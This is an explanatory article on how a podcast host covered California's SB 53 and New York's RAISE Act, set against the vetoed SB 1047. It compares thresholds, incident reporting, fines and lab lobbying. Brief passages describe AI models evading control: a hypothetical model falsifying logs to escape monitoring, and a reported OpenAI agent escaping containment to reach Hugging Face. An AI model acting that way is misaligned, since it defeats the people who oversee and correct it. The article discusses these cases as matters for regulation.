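# Nathaniel Whittemore's coverage of California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

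## Whittemore's podcast and the three bills

Nathaniel Whittemore, an entrepreneur known as NLW, hosts The AI Daily Brief, a daily podcast of AI news and analysis. In 2025 California and New York enacted the first two state laws in the United States aimed specifically at companies that train the most advanced AI models. California's SB 53 is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and New York's RAISE Act is the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act. Both came after a stricter California bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The three bills differ more than their shared vocabulary suggests, so any judgement of how Whittemore covered the two laws has to start from the bills' texts.

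### The host and the show

Whittemore worked in education, start-ups and cryptocurrency before turning to AI. According to his AI Engineer conference biography, *Nathaniel Whittemore (NLW)*, he studied history at Northwestern University, edited Change.org's publication on social entrepreneurship and worked at Learn Capital, an education investment firm. He also hosted The Breakdown, a daily crypto podcast. In 2024, CoinDesk's *Nathaniel Whittemore* still listed him as host of both that show and The AI Breakdown, later renamed The AI Daily Brief.

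In the listing for *The AI Daily Brief*, Whittemore promises topics ranging from creative tools and the disruption of work to "alignment and x-risk", meaning the problem of making AI systems do what people intend and the risk that they cause human extinction. A typical episode combines short headlines with a long argument about one main story. Episodes in May 2026 ran for about half an hour, with a longer essay and a review of the week on weekends. Policy news often has to fit into the headlines. One episode that month had a title about OpenAI and Anthropic becoming consultants, but its headlines covered a White House review of AI models. A segment on a state bill could easily appear in an episode whose title doesn't mention it.

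Every's *How a Top Podcaster Rides the AI Wave* (2024) described the show as top-ranked on the technology charts. The show's page gives no download figures, so its sponsors are the best guide to its audience. In May 2026 they included the consultancy KPMG, the bank-account provider Mercury, the compliance company Drata, and Blitzy, which sells software development to large companies. These advertisers want to reach managers and professionals who buy AI for their firms. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among the sponsors.

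Whittemore sells to the same people through Superintelligent, where he is founder and chief executive. McKinsey's *The Committed Innovator* describes it as a platform of interactive tutorials on using AI in business. By 2026 he was also advertising two other products in his episode notes: a Superintelligent audit that scores a company's readiness for AI agents, and courses from AIDB Training, which bears the show's initials. The AI Daily Brief newsletter has carried Superintelligent's offers too. He therefore gains when businesses adopt AI quickly, which gives him an interest in the industry's growth. His interest in these particular bills is weaker, because a company that sells tutorials and audits does no training runs near the size that would bring it under any of them.

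### SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047, which the legislature passed at the end of August 2024. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to any model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. The number of operations is a rough measure of how capable a model is likely to be. The bill also covered anyone who further trained such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million, and it applied regardless of a company's revenue.

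Before training a model, developers would have needed strong cybersecurity, a way to shut the model down completely, and a written safety protocol, which they would have had to publish with sensitive parts redacted. Before releasing the model, they would have had to test whether it could cause a "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from certain cyberattacks or from crimes by a model acting with little supervision. Other harms of comparable gravity also counted.

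Two other provisions set SB 1047 apart from the later bills. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, and they could not have released a model while an unreasonable risk of one remained. They would also have needed an outside audit every year from 2026, and a senior officer would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance.

If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could seek a fine of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for a later violation. For a $100 million training run, the maximum fines would be $10 million and $30 million. The Attorney General could also ask a court for damages, punitive damages and injunctions.

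### From the veto to SB 53

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 (BillSponsor, *California Senate Bill 1047*). He then convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published its final report in June 2025. Three of the experts he had called on, former state Supreme Court justice Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and academics Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Tour Chayes, summed up their principles as transparency and "trust but verify" (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025).

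Wiener intended his new bill to put that report into law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) called it "much narrower than its predecessor". By the time the committee wrote this, in September 2025, legislators had narrowed the bill further to meet opponents' concerns. They had dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold for the heaviest duties from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They had also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and made developers' assessments of their internal models confidential. Anthropic supported the amended bill, while several business groups opposed it or wanted more changes.

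The Senate gave final approval on 13 September by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after his veto.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations, but counts later rounds of training toward it and drops the cost test. Any company above that threshold is a "frontier developer". It must publish a short transparency report with each new model, including details such as intended uses and restrictions, and must report critical safety incidents to the state. A company that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, counting its affiliates, is a "large frontier developer" and has substantially more obligations.

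Chief among the extra duties is a published safety framework, the developer's account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. The framework has to cover, among other things:

- the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous,
- the safeguards that follow,
- the use of outside evaluators,
- the security of unreleased models,
- the risks of models the company uses only internally.

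"Catastrophic risk" here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

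SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework or face a fine, but it does not set how safe a model has to be. A company can make modest promises in its framework, and it can weaken them later if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith.

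The enforcement section's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. So a lab that is above the computing threshold but has less than $500 million in revenue must report incidents, but faces no fine under that section if it doesn't.

### The RAISE Act

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states. New York legislators introduced their own bill, the RAISE Act, in March 2025 and passed it in June, more than three months before Newsom signed SB 53. The text they passed was closer in spirit to SB 1047.

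Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the original RAISE Act. Like SB 1047, it covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing costs. It also covered models made by distillation, in which developers use a large model to train another. It barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Fines were up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The bill also required an annual outside audit and protected employees and contractors who raised safety concerns.

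The New York Law Journal (2025) reported that Governor Kathy Hochul used a chapter amendment to get a law that went no further in substance than SB 53. In a chapter amendment, a New York governor agrees to sign a bill on condition that lawmakers amend it soon afterwards. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained of "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity".

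Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025. She reportedly signed the June text (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025), but her press release described the deal she had reached with legislators. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the deal's main terms as a new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, incident reports within 72 hours, and fines of $1 million and then $3 million. For about three months, a commentator could therefore describe "the RAISE Act" in two quite different ways and cite a document for either.

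The amendments came before the legislature in January 2026. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed the entire original article and replaced it with one that mostly uses California's wording. It also carries over California's opening findings, which cite "wildfire forecasting and prevention" among the benefits of AI. The Assembly passed the amendments on 11 March and Hochul signed them on 27 March, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*.

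The original act was due to take effect 90 days after the December signing, on 19 March 2026 according to Alston & Bird. On paper, the June version seems to have been in force for eight days before the amendments moved the start date to 1 January 2027.

SB 53 has applied to developers since 1 January 2026. The RAISE Act is law, but as of early December 2026 its duties have not yet begun. Federal efforts to override state AI laws could affect both.

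New York's version still adds requirements to California's. Large developers must file a statement with the Department of Financial Services naming their owners, renew it at least every two years and pay towards the cost of oversight. The department can also write rules that add new reporting duties, a power California did not give its agency. Unlike California's law, the amended act has no whistleblower section.

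| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing cost, and of some costly fine-tuned models | Developers above 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
| What they publish | Safety protocol and audit report, both redacted | Safety framework (large developers) and a transparency report for each new model | Same as SB 53 |
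| Ban on risky releases | Yes | No | No |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and some unpaid advisers | Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | No dedicated protection |
| Maximum fine | 10% of training compute cost, then 30%, for violations that cause harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

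### One incident under three texts

Suppose a developer with well over $500 million in revenue runs a frontier model in offices in San Francisco and New York. At 9 a.m. on Monday, 1 March 2027, its engineers establish that the model has been falsifying logs to escape the company's monitoring. The model did this in ordinary use, not in a test, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, though nobody has been hurt. This is a critical safety incident under both SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which define the term in the same words.

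Under SB 53, the company has 15 days, until 16 March, to notify California's Office of Emergency Services. The report must include only the date, why the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. New York requires the same details within 72 hours, by nine o'clock on Thursday 4 March. That period can start earlier, when the company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. If the engineers knew enough on Saturday morning, the report is due on Tuesday.

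If the model posed an imminent danger to someone's life, both laws would require the company to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that in New York the report to the Department of Financial Services would still be due on its usual schedule. Neither state would release the report to the public, but both are to produce an annual summary with the names removed, starting in January 2027 in California and January 2028 in New York.

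SB 1047 would also have given the company 72 hours to report the failure of its controls to the Attorney General, if the failure demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. The bill would have barred the company from using the model for much beyond training and evaluation if an unreasonable risk remained. SB 53 and the RAISE Act let the developer decide whether to keep using the model, subject to the commitments in its own framework.

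If a manager decides to keep quiet, the company risks a fine of up to $1 million in California. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* allows the same fine for a first violation and up to $3 million for a later one, but gives private citizens no right to sue over violations. In California, SB 53 protects an employee whose job includes managing incident risk from retaliation for taking the matter to the Attorney General. That protection does not extend to contractors, though SB 1047 would have covered them too.

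The bills also differ on theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. SB 1047 listed such theft as a reportable incident wherever it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act count it only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a company would not have to file an incident report with either state if its weights were stolen and nobody was injured.

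## How he reported SB 53 and the RAISE Act against SB 1047

Whittemore devoted an episode to the SB 1047 veto in October 2024, but he has no known segment on SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Neither law was the main story of any episode he released around the time Newsom and Hochul signed them. His fullest later remarks on state rules came in March 2026, when he discussed legislation in California and New York without naming either law. Any detailed comparison of the two laws with SB 1047 must therefore rely on the legislative texts and other commentators.

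### The veto episode

The episode came out on 1 October 2024, two days after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Its notes present the veto as either a missed opportunity for California to oversee the most powerful models or a way of avoiding a law that would have stifled innovation. They don't show which reading Whittemore preferred. They also describe the fight as likely to become national.

Newsom's own reasons do not fully fit either reading. An early California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 quotes his SB 1047 veto message, in which he agreed that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable" but objected that the bill did not rest on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". When he signed SB 53 a year later, he presented oversight and innovation as compatible, saying the law would build public trust while the industry kept growing.

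The forecast of a national fight was right but early, since the next two laws still came from states. The federal fight became much more intense in December 2025, when the White House issued an order against state AI laws. Whittemore did cover the order.

### The weeks around the votes and signings

The AI Daily Brief published notes for 22 episodes in the three periods when SB 53 and the RAISE Act were most likely to be in the news. The notes give each episode's main subject, and none of the episodes was mainly about either law.

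| Event | Episodes | Notes that list headlines | Main stories included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature passes SB 53, 13 September 2025 | 7, from 13 to 19 September | 2 | Office tools, AI-made podcasts, a new OpenAI coding model |
| Newsom signs SB 53, 29 September 2025 | 5, from 29 September to 3 October | 1 | Accenture's job cuts, Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's Sora 2 video app |
| Hochul signs the RAISE Act, 19 December 2025 | 10, from 11 to 22 December | 3 | GPT-5.2, business returns on AI, the year's biggest stories |

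The notes are much weaker evidence about the headlines. Sixteen of the 22 sets of notes don't list the headlines separately, so Whittemore could have spent a minute or two on either law without the notes mentioning it. The notes for 30 September, the day after Newsom signed SB 53, describe only Anthropic's new model and its ability to write code for up to 30 hours.

The closest item is in the notes for 15 December, four days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. That day's main story was OpenAI's adoption of "skills", reusable folders of instructions for AI agents. The headlines included the fallout from the White House order and Republican infighting over AI policy. A news round-up dated the day of the signing covered a new federal technology corps and Senator Bernie Sanders's call to halt data-centre construction, but its notes don't mention New York.

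Whittemore then turned to reviews of the year. The notes for 22 December list the defining stories of 2025, and neither law is among them. On 30 December he forecast the politics of 2026, and the notes list data centres, layoffs, hostility to AI and the elections.

On 9 September, four days before the final Senate vote on SB 53, Whittemore discussed five big debates about AI, including whether policy should speed the technology up or slow it down. It is unclear whether he covered the RAISE Act's passage in June 2025.

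Specialist newsletters gave the bills far more prominence than Whittemore did. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, led a June issue of its newsletter with the RAISE Act and said it would be the most significant state AI law in the country if Hochul signed it. *AI Safety Newsletter #63* opened with SB 53 in September. A general news show wouldn't be expected to cover AI safety bills as prominently as newsletters devoted to the subject, but Whittemore had given the veto of SB 1047 similar prominence a year earlier.

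### March 2026: "The Coming AI Rules Battle"

Whittemore returned to state legislation on 23 March 2026, in the main story of The AI Daily Brief's *The Coming AI Rules Battle* (2026). The story covered a four-page White House plan for a national AI law, and he discussed the state bills as background.

Whittemore argued that AI regulation was bound to become a more prominent issue in 2026, because AI was affecting more people's jobs and communities and because midterm elections were coming. He cited polling from David Shor of Blue Rose Research, a political data firm, in which AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance but was rising faster than any other. In one question, voters strongly preferred funding jobs and basic benefits to beating other countries at AI. Whittemore warned that the wording made that answer very likely, but added that even Trump voters had chosen it by two to one.

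He spent less than a minute on the states. He said AI companies were paying more attention to state legislation, "particularly out of New York and California", and that OpenAI and others were ready to engage further if Washington failed to act. He also mentioned a Wall Street Journal story about Alex Bores, a congressional candidate whom well-funded political groups were attacking for sponsoring AI regulation. Bores sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly, but Whittemore referred only to "bills" and didn't name it.

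The omission is more noticeable because the episode came out during the eight days when the stricter June text of the RAISE Act seems to have been in force, which would have made it a current example of the conflict between state and federal rules he was describing.

He spent longer on a different New York bill, which would limit the legal and medical advice that chatbots can give. He said the bill was meant to let consumers sue over bad advice, but that in practice it would leave such answers to people who were already lawyers and doctors. He pointed to people who had used AI to understand a diagnosis or a medical bill for the first time, and concluded that a heavy-handed version of the bill could be "extremely damaging".

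This is his clearest verdict on a state AI bill in the episode. It is close to the second reading of the SB 1047 veto, in which a well-meant rule deprives the public of something useful. But we can't infer his view of SB 53 or the RAISE Act from it, because neither law restricts what a chatbot may tell its users.

### How the old arguments fit the new laws

SB 1047 had drawn opposition from industry and criticism over liability, its reach and its burden on small companies. Whittemore touched on three of these four issues in March 2026, two of them only by relaying someone else's attack on a federal bill.

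That bill, Senator Marsha Blackburn's, runs to 291 pages. Whittemore called it a "behemoth" and said Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had summed up many people's reaction by predicting ruinous compliance costs for small innovators and endless lawsuits. Opponents had said much the same about SB 1047. Both complaints are much weaker against the laws California and New York ended up with.

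*SB 53 might actually pass*, from the weekly AI newsletter Transformer, called liability SB 1047's most controversial provision and described SB 53 as the bill's "watered-down successor". The Center for AI Safety instead said that SB 1047 would have required specific controls, while SB 53 requires transparency. Both descriptions are fair, though SB 53 is not a pure disclosure law, since California can fine large developers for breaking their own safety frameworks. SB 53 doesn't let the state seek damages for a catastrophe, as SB 1047 would have. It restored little of the oversight that some saw as lost with the veto of SB 1047.

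Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, wrote in *Welcome to the AITX Community AI Policy Update* shortly before the signing that SB 53 carved startups out. He was right about the heaviest duties, but SB 53 still imposes lighter ones on any startup above the computing threshold. Frazier also wrote that SB 53 would encourage other states to pass similar laws, creating a patchwork that could chill innovation.

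His prediction about other states has held up less well so far in New York. Hochul's amendments brought the RAISE Act so close to SB 53 that a company can use largely the same safety framework in both states. The remaining differences do add costs, but these are small for a company with $500 million in revenue.

Whittemore did speak directly about industry resistance in the states. His remark that companies were engaging more with state bills fits the history of SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed. According to Project Liberty's *The AI safety law that Big Tech supported* (2025), most industry executives stayed neutral, which is much less support than the title suggests. The campaign against Bores shows that resistance continued. Whittemore mentioned the increased engagement and the campaign in the same passage and didn't say which he thought mattered more.

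### Rogue agents and outside audits

A later episode, "How We Deal With Rogue AI" (27 August 2026), gives a better idea of the kind of regulation he favours. In it, Whittemore discusses an incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped its containment and reached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He argues in the episode notes that effective safeguards must come from "observed problems rather than imagined futures".

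That is close to Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 lacked an empirical basis. It would count against a bill that made developers test for catastrophes no model had yet caused. It is harder to apply to SB 53. By then, California had required incident reports, which record observed problems, for almost eight months. But the law also makes large developers plan for dangers that may never appear, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. The notes mention neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act, so it is unclear how he would weigh these two requirements.

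In 2026 Illinois required outside audits, which California and New York had dropped from their bills. No known segment by Whittemore covers the Illinois law.

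## How he reported the positions of Anthropic and other labs

Whittemore covered Anthropic, OpenAI and Google constantly in late 2025, but mostly as businesses competing on models and revenue. He has no known segment on Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 or the White House accusation that followed. He did cover the federal attempt to override state AI laws and the industry's spending on elections.

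### Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, five days before the final Senate vote. It was the first large AI company to do so, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. In its announcement, Anthropic (2025) said it would prefer federal rules to a patchwork of state ones, but that advances in AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". It liked SB 53's reliance on disclosure, which it contrasted with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047.

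Its main argument was that competition could weaken labs' voluntary safety practices. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already published safety policies of some kind, but nothing required them to continue. As models became more powerful, a lab could try to get ahead by testing or publishing less, and its rivals would be tempted to follow. A legal duty to disclose would remove that temptation. SB 53 only partly removes it, because a lab can still weaken its safety framework as long as it does so publicly.

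Anthropic also wanted the rules to go further. It warned that a threshold based on computing power could miss some dangerous models. It asked for more detail about developers' tests and for regulators to have the power to update the rules. New York has since gone further than California towards giving regulators that power.

The announcement did not mention the RAISE Act, which New York legislators had passed in June, and support for SB 53 did not imply support for the New York bill. The June text was more like SB 1047, which Anthropic was criticising, than like SB 53.

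Whittemore's notes for the days after the endorsement don't mention it. On 10 September, The AI Daily Brief listed "fresh moves" from Anthropic and two other companies among its headlines, without describing them. The next day Whittemore discussed Microsoft's decision to use Anthropic's Claude models in its office software.

He came closest to the subject on 26 September, three days before Newsom signed SB 53. In a comparison of the leading labs, the notes attribute Anthropic's "reputational struggles" to problems with its coding model and to "political headwinds", which they don't explain. SB 53 may have been one of these, but Anthropic had other disagreements with the Trump administration. Either way, the notes treat politics as a commercial problem for Anthropic and don't discuss whether its position was right.

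Whittemore's notes are a better guide to the topics he covered than to his phrasing, because he may not have written their exact wording. The notes for 28 November include the sentence "The episode is based on the uploaded transcript", which looks like a leftover from an AI writing tool.

### OpenAI, Google and Meta

Wiener wrote to Google, Meta and OpenAI in July 2025 to ask for their views on SB 53, according to Project Liberty. Most executives stayed neutral, while trade groups opposed the bill more actively. The Consumer Technology Association and Chamber of Progress were lobbying against it when Anthropic announced its support, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic endorses California's AI safety bill, SB 53*. A company can stay neutral in its own name while its trade association opposes a bill, so a lab's neutrality is weak evidence of what it wanted.

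OpenAI openly criticized California's approach. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, argued that the United States leads best with "clear, nationwide rules", and gave railroads, aviation and the internet as examples. He said state-by-state rules created friction and duplication.

Anthropic also preferred federal rules, but the two companies differed over what states should do while Congress had passed none. Anthropic was willing to accept a good state law. Lehane's argument counts against any state law, however well drafted, including the RAISE Act.

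Whittemore had compared the labs' policy requests earlier in 2025, before the White House published its AI Action Plan. The notes to The AI Daily Brief's *What the AI Action Plan for the USA Should Be* give each company's main requests:

- OpenAI wanted less regulation and a tough line on China.
- Google wanted fair-use exemptions for AI training, which would let it train models on copyrighted material.
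- Anthropic wanted rigorous national security testing and tighter export controls.

The notes don't give a motive for any of the three labs, though Google's and OpenAI's requests would clearly have saved those companies money or trouble. The notes are about federal policy and don't mention the states.

Google also had a commercial tie to The AI Daily Brief, which carried advertisements for Google's AI products in September, October and December 2025. The ads ran during the week of the White House's attack on Anthropic and again in the week of the executive order against state AI laws. Google was not among the show's sponsors in May 2026. There is no sign that the advertising affected Whittemore's coverage of regulation, but it is relevant to judging how he treats the labs.

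### The charge of regulatory capture

On 14 October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, replied to a post by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Sacks accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture here means shaping the rules to a company's own advantage, often at the expense of smaller rivals. Sacks also called Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups.

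The accusation combines four claims:

1. Anthropic exaggerates the dangers of AI.
2. Its warnings are the main reason states are regulating AI.
3. The resulting laws harm start-ups.
4. Anthropic benefits from those laws and promotes them for that reason.

The history of two state laws can't show whether Anthropic exaggerates, because that depends on how dangerous AI is. A financial benefit wouldn't show that its warnings were insincere either, since a company can profit from saying what it believes.

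The claim that Anthropic caused the state laws is weak in these two cases. New York legislators had passed the RAISE Act in June. SB 53 grew out of a report Newsom commissioned and had already passed the California Senate once before its final stretch, as Transformer reported. Anthropic's endorsement may well have helped in the last week, but that is a much smaller role than Sacks described. Many other state AI laws have little to do with catastrophic risk. Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025) lists deepfakes and algorithmic discrimination among their subjects.

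SB 53 also seems unlikely to do much damage to start-ups, since its heaviest duties don't apply to them. Sacks's complaint is more plausible about state AI laws as a whole, because a small company selling across the country might have to follow many of them.

His claim about Anthropic's interests is the most convincing. Anthropic says SB 53 turns practices it already follows into legal requirements, so the law costs it little and stops competitors from saving money by dropping those practices. This gives Anthropic some advantage, but regulatory capture usually involves an established company burdening smaller rivals, and Anthropic's competitors include Google and Microsoft, which are far larger. The advantage also does not prove that Anthropic supported the law for that reason.

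Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. This was a reasonable answer to any suggestion that Anthropic was hostile to the government, but not to the charge of regulatory capture, because a company can agree with the government on most things and still seek rules that favour it. Pointing to the revenue threshold in SB 53 would have been a better reply.

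A week later, Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Hoffman, LinkedIn's co-founder, had defended Anthropic in the dispute. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected Sacks's claims and stressed common ground with Vice President JD Vance.

Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, after leaving his White House post, on the podcast he co-hosts (Fortune, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, 2026). In that episode, the investor Gavin Baker said people he trusted had told him Amodei had said that Anthropic might one day be the world's only private company. Sacks called this "hubristic". Baker's account was second-hand, and even if Amodei made the remark, it shows ambition but doesn't show that state laws served that ambition.

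Whittemore didn't mention Sacks's first attack in his notes for the days after it. His main story on 17 October was the revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI, then running at about $7 billion and $13 billion a year. He did cover warnings of regulatory capture on 6 November, but they were about OpenAI. They came from policy experts, as part of a backlash after the company's finance chief suggested that the government could provide a "backstop" for investment in data centres.

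He was therefore willing to report such a charge against a major lab. But the two cases are quite different, because a backstop would have shifted some of the industry's financial risk to the public, while SB 53 gave Anthropic new legal duties.

Around the end of January 2026, Whittemore's headlines did include one of Anthropic's conflicts with the government, a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military uses of AI.

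### The patchwork argument and the executive order

Sacks's complaint about state laws was part of a wider argument for federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. An AI company usually offers the same model throughout the country. If states adopt different definitions, deadlines and reporting requirements, the company must either keep track of them all or follow the strictest rules everywhere, which in effect lets one state regulate for the others. Even mild laws can become expensive when there are many of them, and small companies have fewer lawyers to handle them.

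The difficulty is what would replace the state laws. A federal standard would give companies one set of rules. Blocking state laws without a federal standard would remove the patchwork of rules, but also whatever protection those laws provided.

Congress considered the second course in mid-2025, when it debated a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. The House passed the moratorium in a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to Greenberg Traurig. If it had become law, California probably could not have enforced SB 53 until the mid-2030s.

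Supporters then tried to add a similar measure to the annual defence bill and failed again, according to the *AI Policy Newsletter* (2025) of 17 December. Meanwhile, the White House was preparing its own order. A draft leaked on 20 November, and the administration then apparently paused it, according to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025).

President Trump signed the order on 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) lists the patchwork first among the order's three stated concerns about state regulation. The order also had a competitive aim. Shapanka and Gweon (2025), in *President Trump Signs Executive Order to Block State AI Laws*, quote its statement that American AI companies must be "free to innovate" for the country to win the race for supremacy in AI.

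The order works indirectly because a president can't repeal a state law by executive order. It told the Attorney General to set up a task force within 30 days to challenge state AI laws in court. It also attached conditions to federal grants to pressure the states, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2025). *White House Executive Order Creates National AI Policy, Overriding States* (Hayes, Schenck and colleagues, 2025) explains that the order left some state laws alone, including those on children and on state governments' own use of AI. SB 53 and the RAISE Act fall into neither category.

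The order divided Republicans. Axios reported that populists in Trump's movement made a late, failed attempt to change it. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, pushed back against it, as did California's Democratic Attorney General, Rob Bonta.

It is unclear how Whittemore covered the moratorium. He followed the order more closely, covering its paused draft in his headlines on 24 November, in an episode mainly about why talk of an AI bubble was unhelpful. On 1 December he named a political realignment around AI as one of the forces likely to shape the month.

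In its notes for 15 December, The AI Daily Brief described the signed order as "blocking state AI regulation", which overstates the order's effect. SB 53 took effect on schedule two weeks later, and any challenge to it would have to succeed in court. The notes don't identify any of the state laws at risk, so a reader couldn't tell that California had just enacted one and New York was about to.

### Leading the Future

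Whittemore covered the industry's political spending before most of these events, in an August 2025 episode called "The New Politics of AI". It was about Leading the Future, a new super PAC, which is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums for or against candidates but can't donate to them directly or coordinate with their campaigns.

The super PAC Leading the Future launched with $100 million to oppose strict AI regulation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025). Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Fortune (2025) reported that it would start work in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio. At the time, SB 53 was still before the California legislature and the RAISE Act was awaiting Hochul's decision.

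By supporting the committee, Brockman, one of OpenAI's leaders, was helping to fund a campaign against strict regulation in both states while their bills were pending, though his support does not make the committee's position OpenAI's own. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 two weeks after the committee launched, so anyone following both stories could have seen that the labs were divided.

Together with its affiliates, the committee had raised more than $140 million by April 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). In July it still had $31 million for the midterm elections. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) found that, up to then, candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone.

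Whittemore's opinion of the committee's aims is unclear. He returned to the theme on 10 November 2025 in an episode about the government's role in AI, and the notes described the industry as entering "a far more explicitly political era". He also drew on Andreessen Horowitz's research in at least four episodes between September and December, on subjects such as office tools and start-ups' spending on AI. Their notes present the firm as a source of market research and don't mention its political spending. The omission is understandable in episodes about products, but a listener who missed the August episode might not have known that the firm was also campaigning on AI policy.

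### Government oversight in 2026

In 2026, Whittemore gave more attention to public distrust of AI companies. According to an online summary of The AI Daily Brief's *Why the Data Center Fight Has Little to Do With AI* (5 August 2026), he argued that opposition to data centres came from a loss of public control and distrust of powerful technology companies, and that the companies had to radically change how they dealt with communities. The episode also covered a secret White House framework for testing AI safety, and security incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

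This was more critical of large technology companies than his March warning about heavy-handed rules for chatbots, but the two positions are compatible. Someone can want companies to give local people more say over a data centre and still oppose a law restricting what a chatbot may tell its users.

On 11 October 2026 Whittemore spent about three minutes on self-regulation versus government oversight in The AI Daily Brief's *The 5 Debates Shaping AI* (2026). The episode revisited the format of his most popular one, apparently the September 2025 episode on five AI debates. Between 2025 and 2026 the policy question changed from whether to speed AI up or slow it down to who should regulate it. The new question implies that some form of control is needed, but leaves open whether the companies could provide it themselves. His own answer is not known, so the change does not show that he had come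 to favour laws like SB 53.
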